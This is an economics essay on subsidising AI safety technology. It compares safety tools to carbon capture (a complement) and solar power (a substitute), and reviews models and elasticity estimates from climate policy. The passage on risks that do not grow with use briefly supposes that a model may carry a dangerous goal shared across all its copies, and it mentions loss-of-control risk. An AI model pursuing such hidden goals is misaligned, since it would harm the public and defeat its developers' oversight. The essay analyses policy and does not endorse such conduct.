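# Safety technology as a complement to frontier AI: what it means for subsidies

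## Complements, substitutes and what a subsidy does

Governments subsidise some technologies to reduce the damage that others do. Solar panels and chimney filters for coal plants, for example, both cut the pollution from generating electricity. Solar panels replace electricity that coal plants would otherwise have sold, so cheaper panels tend to reduce the amount of coal burnt. A filter makes a coal plant cleaner but leaves it running. Where the law forbids unfiltered plants, cheaper filters also make coal power cheaper to supply, so power companies will keep open or build some plants that they otherwise would not.

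Most tools that make artificial intelligence (AI) safer are more like complements to AI than substitutes for it. They make an AI system less likely to do harm, which also makes it easier to sell and to rely on. A government that subsidizes these tools may therefore lower the risk of each use while increasing the amount of use, and total risk falls only if the first effect is larger.

Economists call the panel a substitute for coal power and the filter a complement to it. The textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses coffee as an example. Doughnuts are a complement to coffee because many coffee drinkers like to dunk them, so people buy more coffee when doughnuts get cheaper. Tea is a substitute because when it gets cheaper, some coffee drinkers switch to it and buy less coffee.

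The case for subsidising either technology rests on an externality, a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that its price doesn't reflect. Smoke from a coal plant harms people who neither buy nor sell its power, and a flu jab protects the patient's colleagues, who pay nothing for it. Markets therefore tend to produce too much smoke and provide too few jabs. A subsidy for panels or filters pays for the benefit missing from their price.

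How easily one thing can stand in for another is a matter of degree, and the usual measure is the elasticity of substitution:

σ = (percentage change in the ratio x₁/x₂) ÷ (percentage change in the ratio p₂/p₁)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of two inputs and p₁ and p₂ their prices. If margarine gets 10 percent cheaper relative to butter and a bakery responds by raising its ratio of margarine to butter by 20 percent, the elasticity is about 2. For left and right shoes it is zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) model growth with a clean and a dirty sector in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. They call the two sectors gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. They expect a high elasticity for energy, because renewable power provides the same services as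 fossil power if suppliers can store and transport it efficiently.

### Three meanings of "complement"

The New Palgrave (1987), a dictionary of economics, remarks that economists have "all too many ways" of saying that tea and coffee are substitutes while bacon and eggs are complements. Three of those ways matter for AI safety, and people easily confuse them.

- **Price.** Two goods are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with doughnuts and coffee.
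- **Mix.** Two inputs are complements if their elasticity of substitution is below 1, so that buyers barely change the proportions when relative prices move.
- **Productivity.** Two inputs are complements if having more of one raises the marginal product of the other, meaning what an extra unit of it would add.

The same pair of inputs can pass one test for complementarity and fail another. Stern (2008), in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, classifies ten elasticities that economists have used and concludes that there is no single true one. He also notes that when production needs only two inputs and output stays fixed, each input must raise the other's marginal product, yet a fall in the price of one can never raise demand for the other. For example, an extra oven makes an extra baker more useful, but a bakery with a fixed order of loaves will buy more ovens and hire fewer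 bakers if ovens get cheaper. So an argument that safety research makes capable models more valuable (the productivity meaning) does not show that cheaper safety research leads to more use of them (the price meaning). The effect of a subsidy depends on the price meaning, because a subsidy is a price cut.

What the bakery example leaves out is that output seldom stays fixed. Course notes from UC Davis' *Gross Substitutes/Complements* split the effect of an input's price into a substitution effect, which changes the mix, and a scale effect, which changes how much the firm makes. For a competitive industry with two inputs and constant returns to scale, the two combine into a short formula. Let k be the share of input 2 in total cost, and let η be the percentage by which sales fall when the product's price rises by 1 percent. If input 2 gets 1 percent dearer, firms shift towards input 1, which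 raises demand for it by kσ percent. The product also gets k percent dearer, sales fall by kη percent, and demand for input 1 falls with them. The net change in demand for input 1 is

k(σ − η) percent.

Conversely, a cheaper input 2 raises demand for input 1 whenever η is larger than σ. A filter cannot replace coal, so σ is close to zero, and the two are complements if customers respond to price at all. If the filter makes up a fifth of the cost of filtered coal power and its price halves, the power gets about 10 percent cheaper. With η at 0.5, the industry then burns about 5 percent more coal. By contrast, solar and coal have a large σ, and demand for electricity responds rather weakly to price, so cheaper panels displace coal.

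The mix test and the price test therefore agree only when η equals 1. An AI safety tool could have an elasticity of substitution well below 1 and still fail to raise demand for AI, if customers hardly cared what AI cost. Such indifference to price seems unlikely for a technology with so many untried uses. The formula also holds the product's quality fixed, but a safety tool often improves it, and a model that customers trust more will sell more at the same price.

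### Counting the harm

Total harm is the product of two quantities:

H = Q × h

Q is the volume of use, meaning how much, how widely and with how much autonomy people deploy a model. The other factor, h, is the risk per use, or the expected harm from one unit of that deployment. Drug policy has used the same accounting. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction* cites a formula by MacCoun and Reuter (2001) in which total harm equals harmfulness per use, times intensity per user, times prevalence of use. Q combines the last two. *Principles of Harm Reduction* also warns that the factors may not be independent, because a less harmful drug may lead some people to start, others to keep using and former users to resume.

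Write Q₀ and h₀ for use and risk per use without a safety tool, and Q₁ and h₁ for the same quantities with it. The tool lowers total harm if

Q₁h₁ < Q₀h₀, which is the same as Q₁/Q₀ < h₀/h₁.

Total harm rises only if use grows by more than a factor of h₀/h₁, where h₀ and h₁ are the expected harm per use before and after the safety tool is added. Suppose a model has a million uses a year and an expected harm of $2 per use, for a total of $2 million, and a tool halves the harm per use to $1. If use doesn't change, total harm falls to $1 million. If use grows by half, total harm is $1.5 million. At two million uses it is back to $2 million, and at three million it is $3 million, more than before the tool was added. A tool that cuts harm per use by a tenth allows about 11 percent more use before total harm rises, while one that cuts it by nine tenths allows ten times as much use. For small changes,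 total harm falls as long as each 1 percent cut in harm per use increases use by less than 1 percent.

In the rule, Q₀ is the use that would have occurred at the same date without the tool. This differs from last year's use because AI use grows for many reasons unrelated to safety. If use would have tripled anyway and the tool makes it quadruple, the tool increases use by a factor of 4/3, and halving the risk per use easily outweighs that increase.

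The other quantity, h₁, is an average over everything people do with the model once the tool exists, and the new uses may be riskier than the old. Suppose 100 units of use each cause a harm of 1, and the tool halves that to 0.5, so total harm falls from 100 to 50. Suppose the tool also leads companies to let the model act unsupervised in jobs that cause a harm of 1 per unit even with the tool. Fifty units of this new use bring total harm back to 100. Use can therefore grow by only 50 percent before total harm exceeds its original level, whereas the simple reading of the rule would have allowed 100 percent.

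Public-health researchers have made this sort of calculation for tobacco. Snus, a moist tobacco held under the lip, does far less damage than cigarettes, so better information about it could help smokers switch but also attract people who would otherwise use nothing. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a modelling estimate that 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to cancel the health gain from each smoker who switched. With a margin that wide, the extra use is not much of a worry. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI safeguards in general, and there is no reason to assume the margin would be as wide.

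*Setting goals for drug policy* recommends minimising total harm, with reducing use as a main way to do so. Minimising harm is a less complete objective for AI, because much of the extra use benefits people. A government could reasonably accept a somewhat higher H in exchange for better medicine. The break-even rule can be used to determine whether total risk rises, but not whether the extra risk is worth taking.

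### What a subsidy changes

A subsidy to a substitute works by reducing Q. Cheaper solar power reduces the number of tonnes of coal used, and the harm from coal falls in proportion because the harm per tonne stays the same. Any harm from the substitute itself must be counted too, which is why snus needed a calculation. When such a subsidy fails, it is usually because buyers add the new product to the old one instead of switching, so the public spends money for little reduction in harm.

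A subsidy to a complement lowers h, the harm per use, but raises Q, the amount of use, so it can increase total harm. Suppose a subsidy pays for enough safety work to cut harm per use by 30 percent. Total harm then returns to its former level if use grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 43 percent. If use grows by only 20 percent, total harm falls by 16 percent, since 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. If use grows by 60 percent, total harm rises by 12 percent, since 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12, even though the safety work achieves the full 30 percent cut in harm per use.

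That example assumes that developers would have done none of the work without the subsidy. Additionality is economists' term for the share of subsidised work that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose it is one half, so that developers would have cut risk per use to 0.85 of its starting level without the subsidy. The subsidy then cuts it only from 0.85 to 0.7, and use can grow by 21 percent, rather than 43, before total harm exceeds what it would have been without the subsidy. The same 20 percent rise in use leaves total harm almost the same as without the subsidy. Low additionality is usually criticised as a waste of money. With a complement it can also reduce safety, because a subsidy for work that developers would have done anyway still lowers their costs, which can increase use.

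Research meant to make models safer can also make them more capable, an effect called a capability spillover. A spillover raises Q, since a more capable model has more uses, and it may raise h if the new abilities are dangerous.

### Frontier models and the alignment tax

The AI systems discussed here are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "frontier" has become almost a term of art for large general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini. Developers make these models safer in two broad ways, alignment and safeguards. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, mostly through training. Safeguards are measures around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs,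 monitoring, and limits on access.

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by making a model safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and define the tax as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. In their model of competing developers, a parameter θ sets the size of the tax. A developer's safety is proportional to its performance raised to the power −θ, so when θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of safety spending buys. When θ is zero, higher performance does not reduce safety. θ can also be negative, which Jensen and colleagues think might happen where customers consider only safe systems to perform well. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that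 drove well but crashed often.

Developers have reasons to avoid a positive tax. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on outsiders, and a developer that slows down to prevent it may lose to one that does not. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points to a long literature on how such externalities and competition encourage risk-taking. A subsidy that lowers the tax can therefore change what developers do, and lower h. When the tax is already negative, the safer model is the better product, and developers have a commercial motive to build it without a subsidy. Additionality is therefore likely to be low where safety technology raises Q most, which is also where a subsidy is hardest to justify.

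### Risks that do not grow with use

The formula H = Q × h fits fraud, bad medical advice and most other harms that arise from individual uses. It can also fit rare disasters when each use has an independent chance p of causing one. The chance of at least one disaster in Q uses is then 1 − (1 − p)^Q, which is close to Q × p while that product is small. If p is one in a million and Q is 10,000, the risk is about 1 percent, and it stays about 1 percent if p halves and Q doubles.

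That calculation depends on the risk from each use being independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so if one copy has a dangerous goal then probably all of them do. The first thousand uses may settle whether disaster happens, and the next million may add very little risk. Jensen and colleagues don't model use at all. They give each developer some probability of avoiding disaster, and in the main version of their model they multiply these probabilities together. Two developers at 90 percent each give an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster, however many customers they serve. A third would lower it to 73 percent, so the risk in this model depends on how many developers build such systems and how carefully they do it.

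For some researchers the main danger lies in building the system at all. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if companies soon build AI that far surpasses humans in every strategically relevant activity, and they want governments to develop the means to halt such work. If they are right, the accounting needs another term:

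H = F + Q × h

F is the expected harm from bringing a model into existence, whatever anyone later does with it. A subsidy that halves h doesn't reduce F unless the method it funds would also keep a much more capable system under control. The subsidy may even raise F if revenue from safer products funds the next, more dangerous model. People who disagree about safety subsidies often disagree about the size of F, and measuring Q or h won't settle that. But even Barnett and Scher list misuse by malicious actors among the main risks, and misuse depends on how many people can access a model.

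### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

People who work on technology risk use terms that only partly overlap with the economists'. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that the order in which technologies arrive affects how dangerous they are. It advises governments and funders to delay risk-increasing technologies, meaning those that do damage gradually or could cause a catastrophe, and to bring forward technologies that reduce the risk. The paper sorts these risk-reducing technologies into three categories. The examples below come from a chapter of the same title by Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors.

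| Category | How it reduces risk | Examples in Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants; coded locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology | Seat belts and airbags; encryption that withstands quantum computers |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Clean energy; replacements for chemicals that deplete the ozone layer |

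"Safety technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary talk about AI, where it usually includes alignment, safeguards and security tools. Alignment counts as safety technology because it changes the model itself. Software that protects a hospital's network from AI-assisted hackers doesn't change the hackers' model, so it is classed as defensive technology.

The categories are based on how a technology reduces risk, not on how it affects demand for the risky technology. Substitutes reduce use of the risky technology almost by definition. Safety technologies will usually be complements, and defensive ones may or may not be. Seat belts make driving more attractive to anyone who worries about crashes, so they are probably complements to cars, whether or not one counts a belt as part of the car (Sandberg does not, though the distinction looks weak). Encryption that resists quantum computers,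 by contrast, protects people who never buy a quantum computer and gives nobody much reason to build more of them. A defensive tool of that sort lowers h and leaves Q roughly unchanged, which makes it a better candidate for subsidy than its category alone would suggest.

The other difference is that differential technology development concerns timing, whereas H = Q × h describes a single moment. Sandberg's worry about AI is that powerful systems might arrive before anyone has a method of making them safe. On that view, a subsidy for alignment could be worthwhile even if it led to much more use later, as long as the method came first. It would defeat its purpose if it also made the powerful systems arrive sooner. Sandbrink (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2022 paper, keeps the three categories under a new name and maintains that anticipating a technology's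 effects is sometimes feasible. Sandberg is more specific about when, writing that the approach works best when a protective technology acts mainly through direct effects, and less well when there are knock-on effects or the technology is general-purpose. Extra use of a safer model is a knock-on effect, and frontier AI is among the most general-purpose technologies.

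## Subsidies for clean electricity

Supporters of subsidies for solar and wind power usually hope that clean power will eventually outcompete dirty power without help, so that governments can stop paying. Acemoglu and colleagues worked out when that hope is reasonable. The answer depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy (σ), which economists have estimated at values from 0.5 to infinity.

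### A model of clean and dirty research

The economy in the model makes one final good, Y, out of a clean input C and a dirty input D:

Y = (C^((σ−1)/σ) + D^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is very large, the formula approaches Y = C + D, so one unit of clean input can replace one unit of dirty input, however many units have already been replaced. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/C + 1/D). Output is then always less than D, so it can't keep growing unless the dirty input grows too, however much clean input there is.

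Dirty production damages the environment. If S is the quality of the environment now, its quality in the next period is

(1 + δ)S − ξD

where ξ is the damage from each unit of dirty input and δ is the rate at which the environment repairs itself. Because repair is proportional to S, a damaged environment heals more slowly, and if S ever falls to zero it stays there. Acemoglu and colleagues call that an environmental disaster. The environment can absorb a modest, steady amount of dirty production indefinitely, but not an amount that grows forever.

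Whether dirty production keeps growing depends on what researchers choose to work on. Each scientist in the model tries to improve either clean or dirty machines. A successful one makes an existing machine better by a fixed percentage and earns the profit on it for one period. If success is equally likely in both sectors, the expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, is

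(pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here p is the price of each input, L is the number of workers in each sector, A is the average quality of each sector's machines, and α is the weight of machines in production, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. The price term draws scientists towards the more expensive input, normally the one with less advanced technology. The worker term measures market size, since a better machine sells more copies in a bigger sector. The last term reflects existing productivity, because a 10 percent improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10 percent improvement to a bad one.

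So high prices favour the backward sector while existing productivity favours the advanced one, and σ determines which side market size joins. If the two inputs substitute easily, workers crowd into the more productive sector and scientists follow them. If they substitute badly, the economy needs the backward sector's output anyway and has to put more workers there. Putting the three forces together, the profit ratio is roughly

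(Ac/Ad)^((1−α)(σ−1))

If clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, the return to clean research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs. Clean research pays about 40 percent as much as dirty research when σ is 3, and less than 2 percent as much when σ is 10. When σ is 0.5, clean research pays about 26 percent more than dirty research.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that fossil technology starts well ahead, so if σ is above 1 and the government does nothing, every scientist works on dirty machines. The lead then widens, and dirty production grows without limit and leads to disaster. High substitutability eventually makes the subsidy work, but it makes things worse until someone intervenes.

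### When a temporary subsidy is enough

A government can break the pattern by paying scientists to work on clean machines. Once those machines are far enough ahead, clean research pays better than dirty research and the payments can stop. What happens to dirty production after that is less obvious. Better clean machines make the whole economy richer, and a richer economy can afford more of everything, including machines for the dirty sector. In the long run, dirty production moves in proportion to

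Ac^(1 − σ(1−α))

With α at one third, the exponent is zero when σ is 1.5, and this gives the model its main dividing line.

If σ is at least 1/(1−α), or 1.5 here, the inputs are strong substitutes. Dirty production stops growing once research has switched to clean technology, and above 1.5 it shrinks. With σ at 3 the exponent is −1, so each doubling of clean productivity halves dirty production. With strong substitutes, a temporary research subsidy is enough to prevent disaster, provided the environment starts in good enough condition to survive while clean technology catches up.

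When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is between 1 and 1.5, clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes. The subsidy still moves every scientist into clean research, but dirty production keeps rising because economic growth increases it by more than the switch to clean inputs reduces it. With σ at 1.2, doubling clean productivity raises dirty production by about 15 percent. Throughout this range, the government has to intervene permanently.

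If σ is below 1, clean and dirty inputs are complements, and a research subsidy has no lasting effect. Even without a subsidy, scientists work in the less advanced clean sector until it catches up, then divide their efforts between the two sectors. Output can grow forever only if dirty production does too, so the only way to avoid disaster is to halt growth.

Even in the favourable case, the shift to clean production can be slow. In simulations by Acemoglu and colleagues, clean inputs reach 90 percent of production within 30 years when σ is 10, but take more than a century when σ is 3, even though research switches immediately. Delay is harmful because the fossil lead grows in the meantime. With σ at 10 and a very low discount rate, a ten-year delay reduces welfare as much as a permanent 8.5 percent cut in consumption.

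### Why the best policy also taxes carbon

A research subsidy does not affect how much coal power companies burn this year, but a carbon tax reduces it by immediately making dirty production more expensive. The tax also discourages dirty research by shrinking the market for dirty machines, so in principle a government could rely on the tax alone.

Without a subsidy, the carbon tax would have to both reduce current emissions and encourage clean research. Scientists in the model earn nothing from later inventions that build on theirs, so they undervalue clean research even when the price of carbon is right. To make up for that with a tax alone, the government has to set it higher than the damage from current emissions would justify, and people lose more consumption than they need to. In one simulation by Acemoglu and colleagues, with σ at 10 and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, a tax on its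 own has to start 40 times higher than a tax combined with a subsidy. With both policies, the carbon tax can be small, and if clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes, the tax can eventually end, as can the subsidy.

All of this assumes that clean technology replaces dirty technology. Acemoglu and colleagues also model an economy with only one kind of machine, which scientists can make either more productive or less polluting. A subsidy for pollution-cutting research can still prevent disaster in this version, but the government has to pay it forever, and the economy grows more slowly because scientists have left productivity research. They attribute this to the cleaner technology complementing the dirty one instead of replacing it. Carbon capture fits this version much better than solar power does. Most AI safety tools also fit it, although some have paying customers, whereas nobody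 in the model would pay for lower pollution.

### How substitutable clean and dirty energy are

Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate σ, but ran their simulations with values of 3 and 10. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017), in *Substitution Between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, offered what they called the first macroeconomic evidence on its value. They fitted production functions like the one above to data on up to 26 countries from 1995 to 2009, to find the σ that best explained how much output each country got from its mix of inputs. Both of their estimates were above the 1.5 line. For electricity, they compared clean and fossil generating capacity and found a σ of about 2. For other industries, they compared electricity, which they counted as clean, with fuel that firms burnt themselves, and found a σ close to 3.

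The electricity result is fragile. Wiskich (2023), in *Perfect So Far?*, reran it and found that it depended on including Luxembourg, which Papageorgiou and colleagues had themselves said should be left out because it trades so much of its electricity. Without Luxembourg, the estimate goes past infinity, into a region where a mix of clean and dirty capacity is always worse than having only one of them, which doesn't describe a real power system.

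Wiskich's own study covers wind and solar power in 14 countries or regions between 2000 and 2020, leaving out places with a lot of hydropower, nuclear power or electricity trade. The main result is perfect substitution, or an infinite σ. This means that wind and solar replace fossil plants at a constant but low rate, with one unit of wind and solar output replacing plants that would once have produced 0.57 units. The remaining fossil plants stay open for hours without enough wind or sun, and run less often. Keeping them open matters a great deal for the cost of the system but less for the climate, because an idle gas plant burns no fuel.

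I would not take the infinity literally, and neither does Wiskich.

The production function allows at most perfect substitution, and without that limit most of the estimates fall in the same impossible region as the Luxembourg result. Fossil plants also last for decades, and owners will not replace many of those still standing. In Wiskich's method, this delay looks like easy substitution. Assuming that owners take five years to adjust lowers σ to 2.3. The data also include no country that got more than half its power from wind and solar, and detailed grid simulations suggest that substitution gets harder as that share rises.

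Factories face a different choice, between running a process on electricity and burning gas or oil on site. Jo (2021), in *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy with Directed Technical Change*, studied that choice in 12,864 French manufacturing firms from 1995 to 2015. Firms that buy a lot of electricity get a discount, so the price a firm pays depends partly on its own decisions. To correct for this, Jo took each firm's price from before the study began and updated it with national price changes, which no single firm controls. The estimated elasticity of substitution ranges from 1.6 to 2.2, or is 3.0 when firms are weighted by energy use. Jo and Karydas (2024), in *Firm Heterogeneity, Industry Dynamics and Climate Policy*, point out that nuclear and renewable plants supplied over 90 percent of France's electricity, so it is fair to count it as clean. They also find that the elasticity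 rose from just above 2 in 1995 to over 5 in 2015, and they attribute part of the rise to inflexible firms going out of business.

The French data also provide a rare test of the model's account of research. Fossil energy was cheaper throughout, and with σ above 1 the model predicts that innovation will favour it. The final version of Jo's paper, *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy with Biased Technical Change* (2025), reports that technical change did mostly favour dirty energy, with a recent shift towards clean.

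Sousa (2025), in *The Aggregate Green Elasticity of Substitution*, gets a far lower estimate, 0.50, by looking at all the energy that Americans use, including petrol and home heating. The study covers the 48 contiguous states from 1991 to 2022, without 2020. World prices for oil, gas and coal affect each state differently, depending on which fuels it relies on, and Sousa used those differences to measure how much states changed their energy mix when fossil energy became more expensive. The margin of error runs from just above zero to just below 1, and most of the robustness checks fall between 0.44 and 0.61. In the model, an estimate of 0.50 makes clean and dirty energy complements, which means that subsidies fail and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

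There is good reason to doubt that reading, because Sousa measures how states respond within a year, or two years in one check, and car fleets and power stations take longer than that to replace. Casey, Gao and Kruse-Andersen (2026), in *Some Macroeconomic Evidence on Substitution*, also use US data and find an elasticity well below 1 in the short run but close to 1 in the long run. Lebbe and Heylen (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy*, put the elasticity between 2 and 3 once technology and infrastructure have had time to respond to prices.

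| Study | What replaces what | Elasticity | Case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papageorgiou and colleagues | Clean for fossil generating capacity | About 2 | Strong substitutes |
| Papageorgiou and colleagues | Electricity for fuel in other industries | Close to 3 | Strong substitutes |
| Wiskich | Wind and solar for fossil capacity | Infinite, or 2.3 with slow adjustment | Strong substitutes |
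| Jo | Electricity for fuel in French factories | 1.6 to 3.0 | Strong substitutes |
| Sousa | Clean for dirty energy across the US economy | 0.50 | Complements |
| Casey and colleagues | Clean for dirty energy across the US economy | Close to 1 in the long run | Borderline |
| Lebbe and Heylen | Clean for dirty energy | 2 to 3 in the long run | Strong substitutes |

### Intermittency, storage and transport

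Part of the gap between these numbers comes from transport. It accounts for 53 percent of US energy spending in Sousa's data, and more than 99 percent of that money goes to fossil fuels. Cheaper solar power does little for someone who owns a petrol car. When Sousa combines Jo's upper figure of 3 for businesses with much lower values for transport (0.3) and homes (0.1), the elasticity for the whole economy is about 0.62. So French factories can be as flexible as Jo says even if the economy as a whole is less flexible.

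The same calculation suggests that extra flexibility would come from electrifying transport. The economy-wide elasticity stays at 0.50 if the share of clean electricity rises by 10 percent and nothing else changes, but it rises to 0.54 if electricity replaces 10 percent of the fuel used in transport. This small gain would come from electric vehicles and chargers, which a subsidy for solar farms doesn't pay for.

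Transport does not explain all of the disagreement with Wiskich, because Sousa's estimate for electricity generation alone is only 0.52. The rest is mostly about method. Wiskich argues that studies based on price changes tend to understate σ. For years wind and solar power got cheaper but were still too expensive to buy, so data from those years make buyers look unresponsive to price. Wiskich also notes that an elasticity below 1 makes no sense for electricity in the long run, since it would mean that a country with no clean plants could generate no power. For power generation over a decade or two, a value well above 1 is therefore much more plausible than 0.52, at least while wind and solar supply less than half the total.

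Beyond that share, the weather becomes the main obstacle. A solar panel can replace a gas plant at noon but not at night, so each new panel is worth less once there is plenty of power at noon. Batteries change this by moving the noon surplus into the evening. Gentile (2023), in *Relying on Intermittency*, builds the problem into a climate model and finds that σ depends heavily on how far storage has developed. Without government help, the model's economy develops too little storage. *How constant is constant elasticity of substitution?* describes a more hopeful mechanism, in which σ changes with the share of clean energy and speeds up the transition. Sousa looked for a rise of this kind in the United States and found none. Recalculating the elasticity with 2007 spending patterns gives 0.54, slightly more than the 0.50 for 2022.

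### Whether clean power displaces fossil power

Whether a clean subsidy cuts emissions depends on σ and on η, the price response of energy demand. In *The Macroeconomics of Clean Energy Subsidies*, Casey, Jeon and Traeger (2023) show that the subsidy raises fossil use in a standard climate-economy model whenever σ is smaller than η. This is the same rule that separates coal filters from solar panels.

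As a rough calculation, suppose clean energy makes up a quarter of energy costs and a subsidy makes it 20 percent cheaper. With σ at 2 and η at 0.5, fossil use falls by about 7.5 percent. With Sousa's σ of 0.5 and a weak demand response (η of 0.3), it falls by 1 percent. If η is 1 instead, it rises by 2.5 percent. Under Sousa's estimate, then, clean subsidies raise fossil use only if demand for energy is also fairly sensitive to price.

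Casey, Jeon and Traeger used a full model of the American economy to estimate the effect of a 20 percent subsidy, about the size of the one in the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Emissions rise by about 1.6 percent when σ and η are both close to 1, and fall by about 6.6 percent when σ is about 2. In the 2023 version of their paper, they call the parameters behind the rise "standard", while in a later version they describe them more cautiously as some of the commonly used ones. Even with σ at 2, the best constant subsidy cuts emissions by 3.4 percent, compared with 40 percent for the best constant tax on dirty energy. The tax makes energy more expensive, so people use less of it as well as switching to clean sources, whereas the subsidy encourages them to use more energy.

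Between 2010 and 2022, US consumption of dirty energy fell by more in absolute terms than consumption of clean energy rose. Sousa reports that dirty energy fell by 4 percent and clean energy rose by 42 percent, but the average state in the data used about 18 times as much dirty energy as clean. Some of the fall must have come from more efficient cars and power plants, so these totals don't show how far wind and solar replaced dirty energy rather than adding to it.

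Global electricity figures are easier to interpret because they leave out cars and boilers. According to the energy think tank Ember, solar and wind generated about 400 terawatt-hours more in the first half of 2025 than in the first half of 2024. Demand for electricity grew by about 370 terawatt-hours, and fossil generation fell by 0.3 percent. Almost all the new clean power met new demand rather than replacing existing coal and gas generation.

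Solar power that meets new demand still counts as displacement if the demand would have grown anyway, since coal and gas plants would otherwise have supplied most of the increase. It counts as addition to the extent that cheap solar power created the demand. Displacement probably accounts for most of it, because electricity use responds rather weakly to price and much of the growth comes from rising incomes, air conditioning and data centres. However, the effect on the climate depends on the total carbon dioxide that power plants emit, so a subsidy that only stops this total from rising leaves most of the problem in place.

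### The US tax credits after July 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act offered tax credits for new clean power plants into the 2030s. A tax and spending law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 ended the credits early for wind and solar. Projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 can still claim them, but later ones qualify only if they are running by the end of 2027. Congress did not replace the credits with a carbon tax.

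In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, ending a subsidy early does no harm if clean technology is already far enough ahead for research and investment to continue without it. Wind power has plausibly reached that point, as Sousa cites a 74 percent fall in its US generating cost since 2010. It is much less clear that a whole power system running mainly on wind and sun has done so. The results of Casey and colleagues imply that removing a 20 percent subsidy for all clean energy would raise US emissions by about 7 percent if σ is 2, and slightly lower them if σ is just below 1. The law's effect should be smaller than either figure because it kept the credits for nuclear plants and batteries into the 2030s. If Gentile is right about storage, the battery credit may be the more valuable of the two, since batteries make each additional solar panel a better substitute for gas.

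## Subsidies for carbon capture

Carbon capture is the climate technology most like an AI safety tool, because it makes fossil fuel less harmful and therefore easier to keep using. Equipment at a power station or factory removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust, and a pipeline carries it to an underground storage site.

Unlike some AI safety work, carbon capture doesn't make the product better for the customer. Electricity from a plant with capture equipment is the same as any other electricity but costs more to make, so companies rarely install the equipment without a subsidy, a carbon price, a legal requirement or a buyer for the carbon dioxide.

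### Two subsidies in one model

Kalkuhl, Edenhofer and Lessmann (2014), in *The Role of Carbon Capture and Sequestration Policies for Climate Change Mitigation*, asked how well subsidies for carbon capture or renewable energy could substitute for a missing carbon price. Their model of the world economy has three kinds of electricity: ordinary fossil power, fossil power with capture, and renewable power, which gets cheaper as companies build more of it. Fossil fuel comes from a stock containing 4,000 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC), and extraction costs rise as the best deposits run out.

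A plant with carbon capture traps 95 percent of its carbon. It needs about 20 percent more fuel for each unit of electricity because the capture equipment uses energy. Its power costs about 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour. The government has to keep all emissions from electricity within a budget of 150 GtC, which is roughly electricity's share of a two-degree limit on warming.

If the government can tax carbon as it likes, it meets the carbon budget at a cost equivalent to about 0.24 percent of consumption. Kalkuhl and colleagues also fix the tax at some fraction of its ideal level and let the government meet the budget by adding the best possible capture subsidy, renewable subsidy or mixture of the two. Real governments would choose worse subsidies, so the resulting costs are lower bounds.

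With a lower carbon tax, the capture subsidy has to be larger to keep emissions within the budget, and companies extract more fuel. If the tax is below half its ideal level, they extract more between 2010 and 2100 than they would with no climate policy. Below 13 percent of the ideal tax, no capture subsidy can keep emissions within the budget. A renewable subsidy can always do so, but with no carbon tax it costs 8.6 times as much as the ideal tax. Combining the two subsidies reduces that to about five times.

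Fossil use grows partly because the subsidy has to make electricity very cheap. The elasticity of substitution between the three kinds of power is 3, so ordinary fossil power keeps some customers even when power with carbon capture is cheaper. For companies to sell ten times as much power with carbon capture as ordinary fossil power, its price must be less than half that of ordinary fossil power (2.15 cubed is about 10). This lowers the overall price of electricity, so people use more of it.

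An elasticity of 3 is probably too low for those two kinds of power, since the electricity is identical and a company can fit the equipment to a plant it already owns. When Kalkuhl and colleagues raise the elasticity between all three kinds to 6, the cost of the combined policy falls to about 2.5 times that of the ideal policy. The capture subsidy on its own still fails to keep emissions within the budget.

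Rough arithmetic suggests why. Burning all 4,000 GtC with 95 percent capture would release 200 GtC, which is over the budget. With 97 percent capture it would release 120 GtC, and the model can meet the budget with a capture subsidy alone, though at about 19 times the ideal cost. If the ground held only 1,000 GtC, 95 percent capture would release 50 GtC, and the subsidy would cost about 1.5 times the ideal. The arithmetic is only a guide, because companies might leave the most expensive fuel in the ground, but it correctly separates the feasible cases from the infeasible ones when Kalkuhl and colleagues vary the fuel stock, the capture rate or the budget.

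### Why capture can be the cheaper stopgap

The results are more favorable to carbon capture if a carbon tax is delayed rather than never introduced. In one set of runs, governments rely on subsidies for 60 years and introduce the ideal tax in 2070. The table shows the cost of meeting the budget as a multiple of the cost with an ideal tax from the start.

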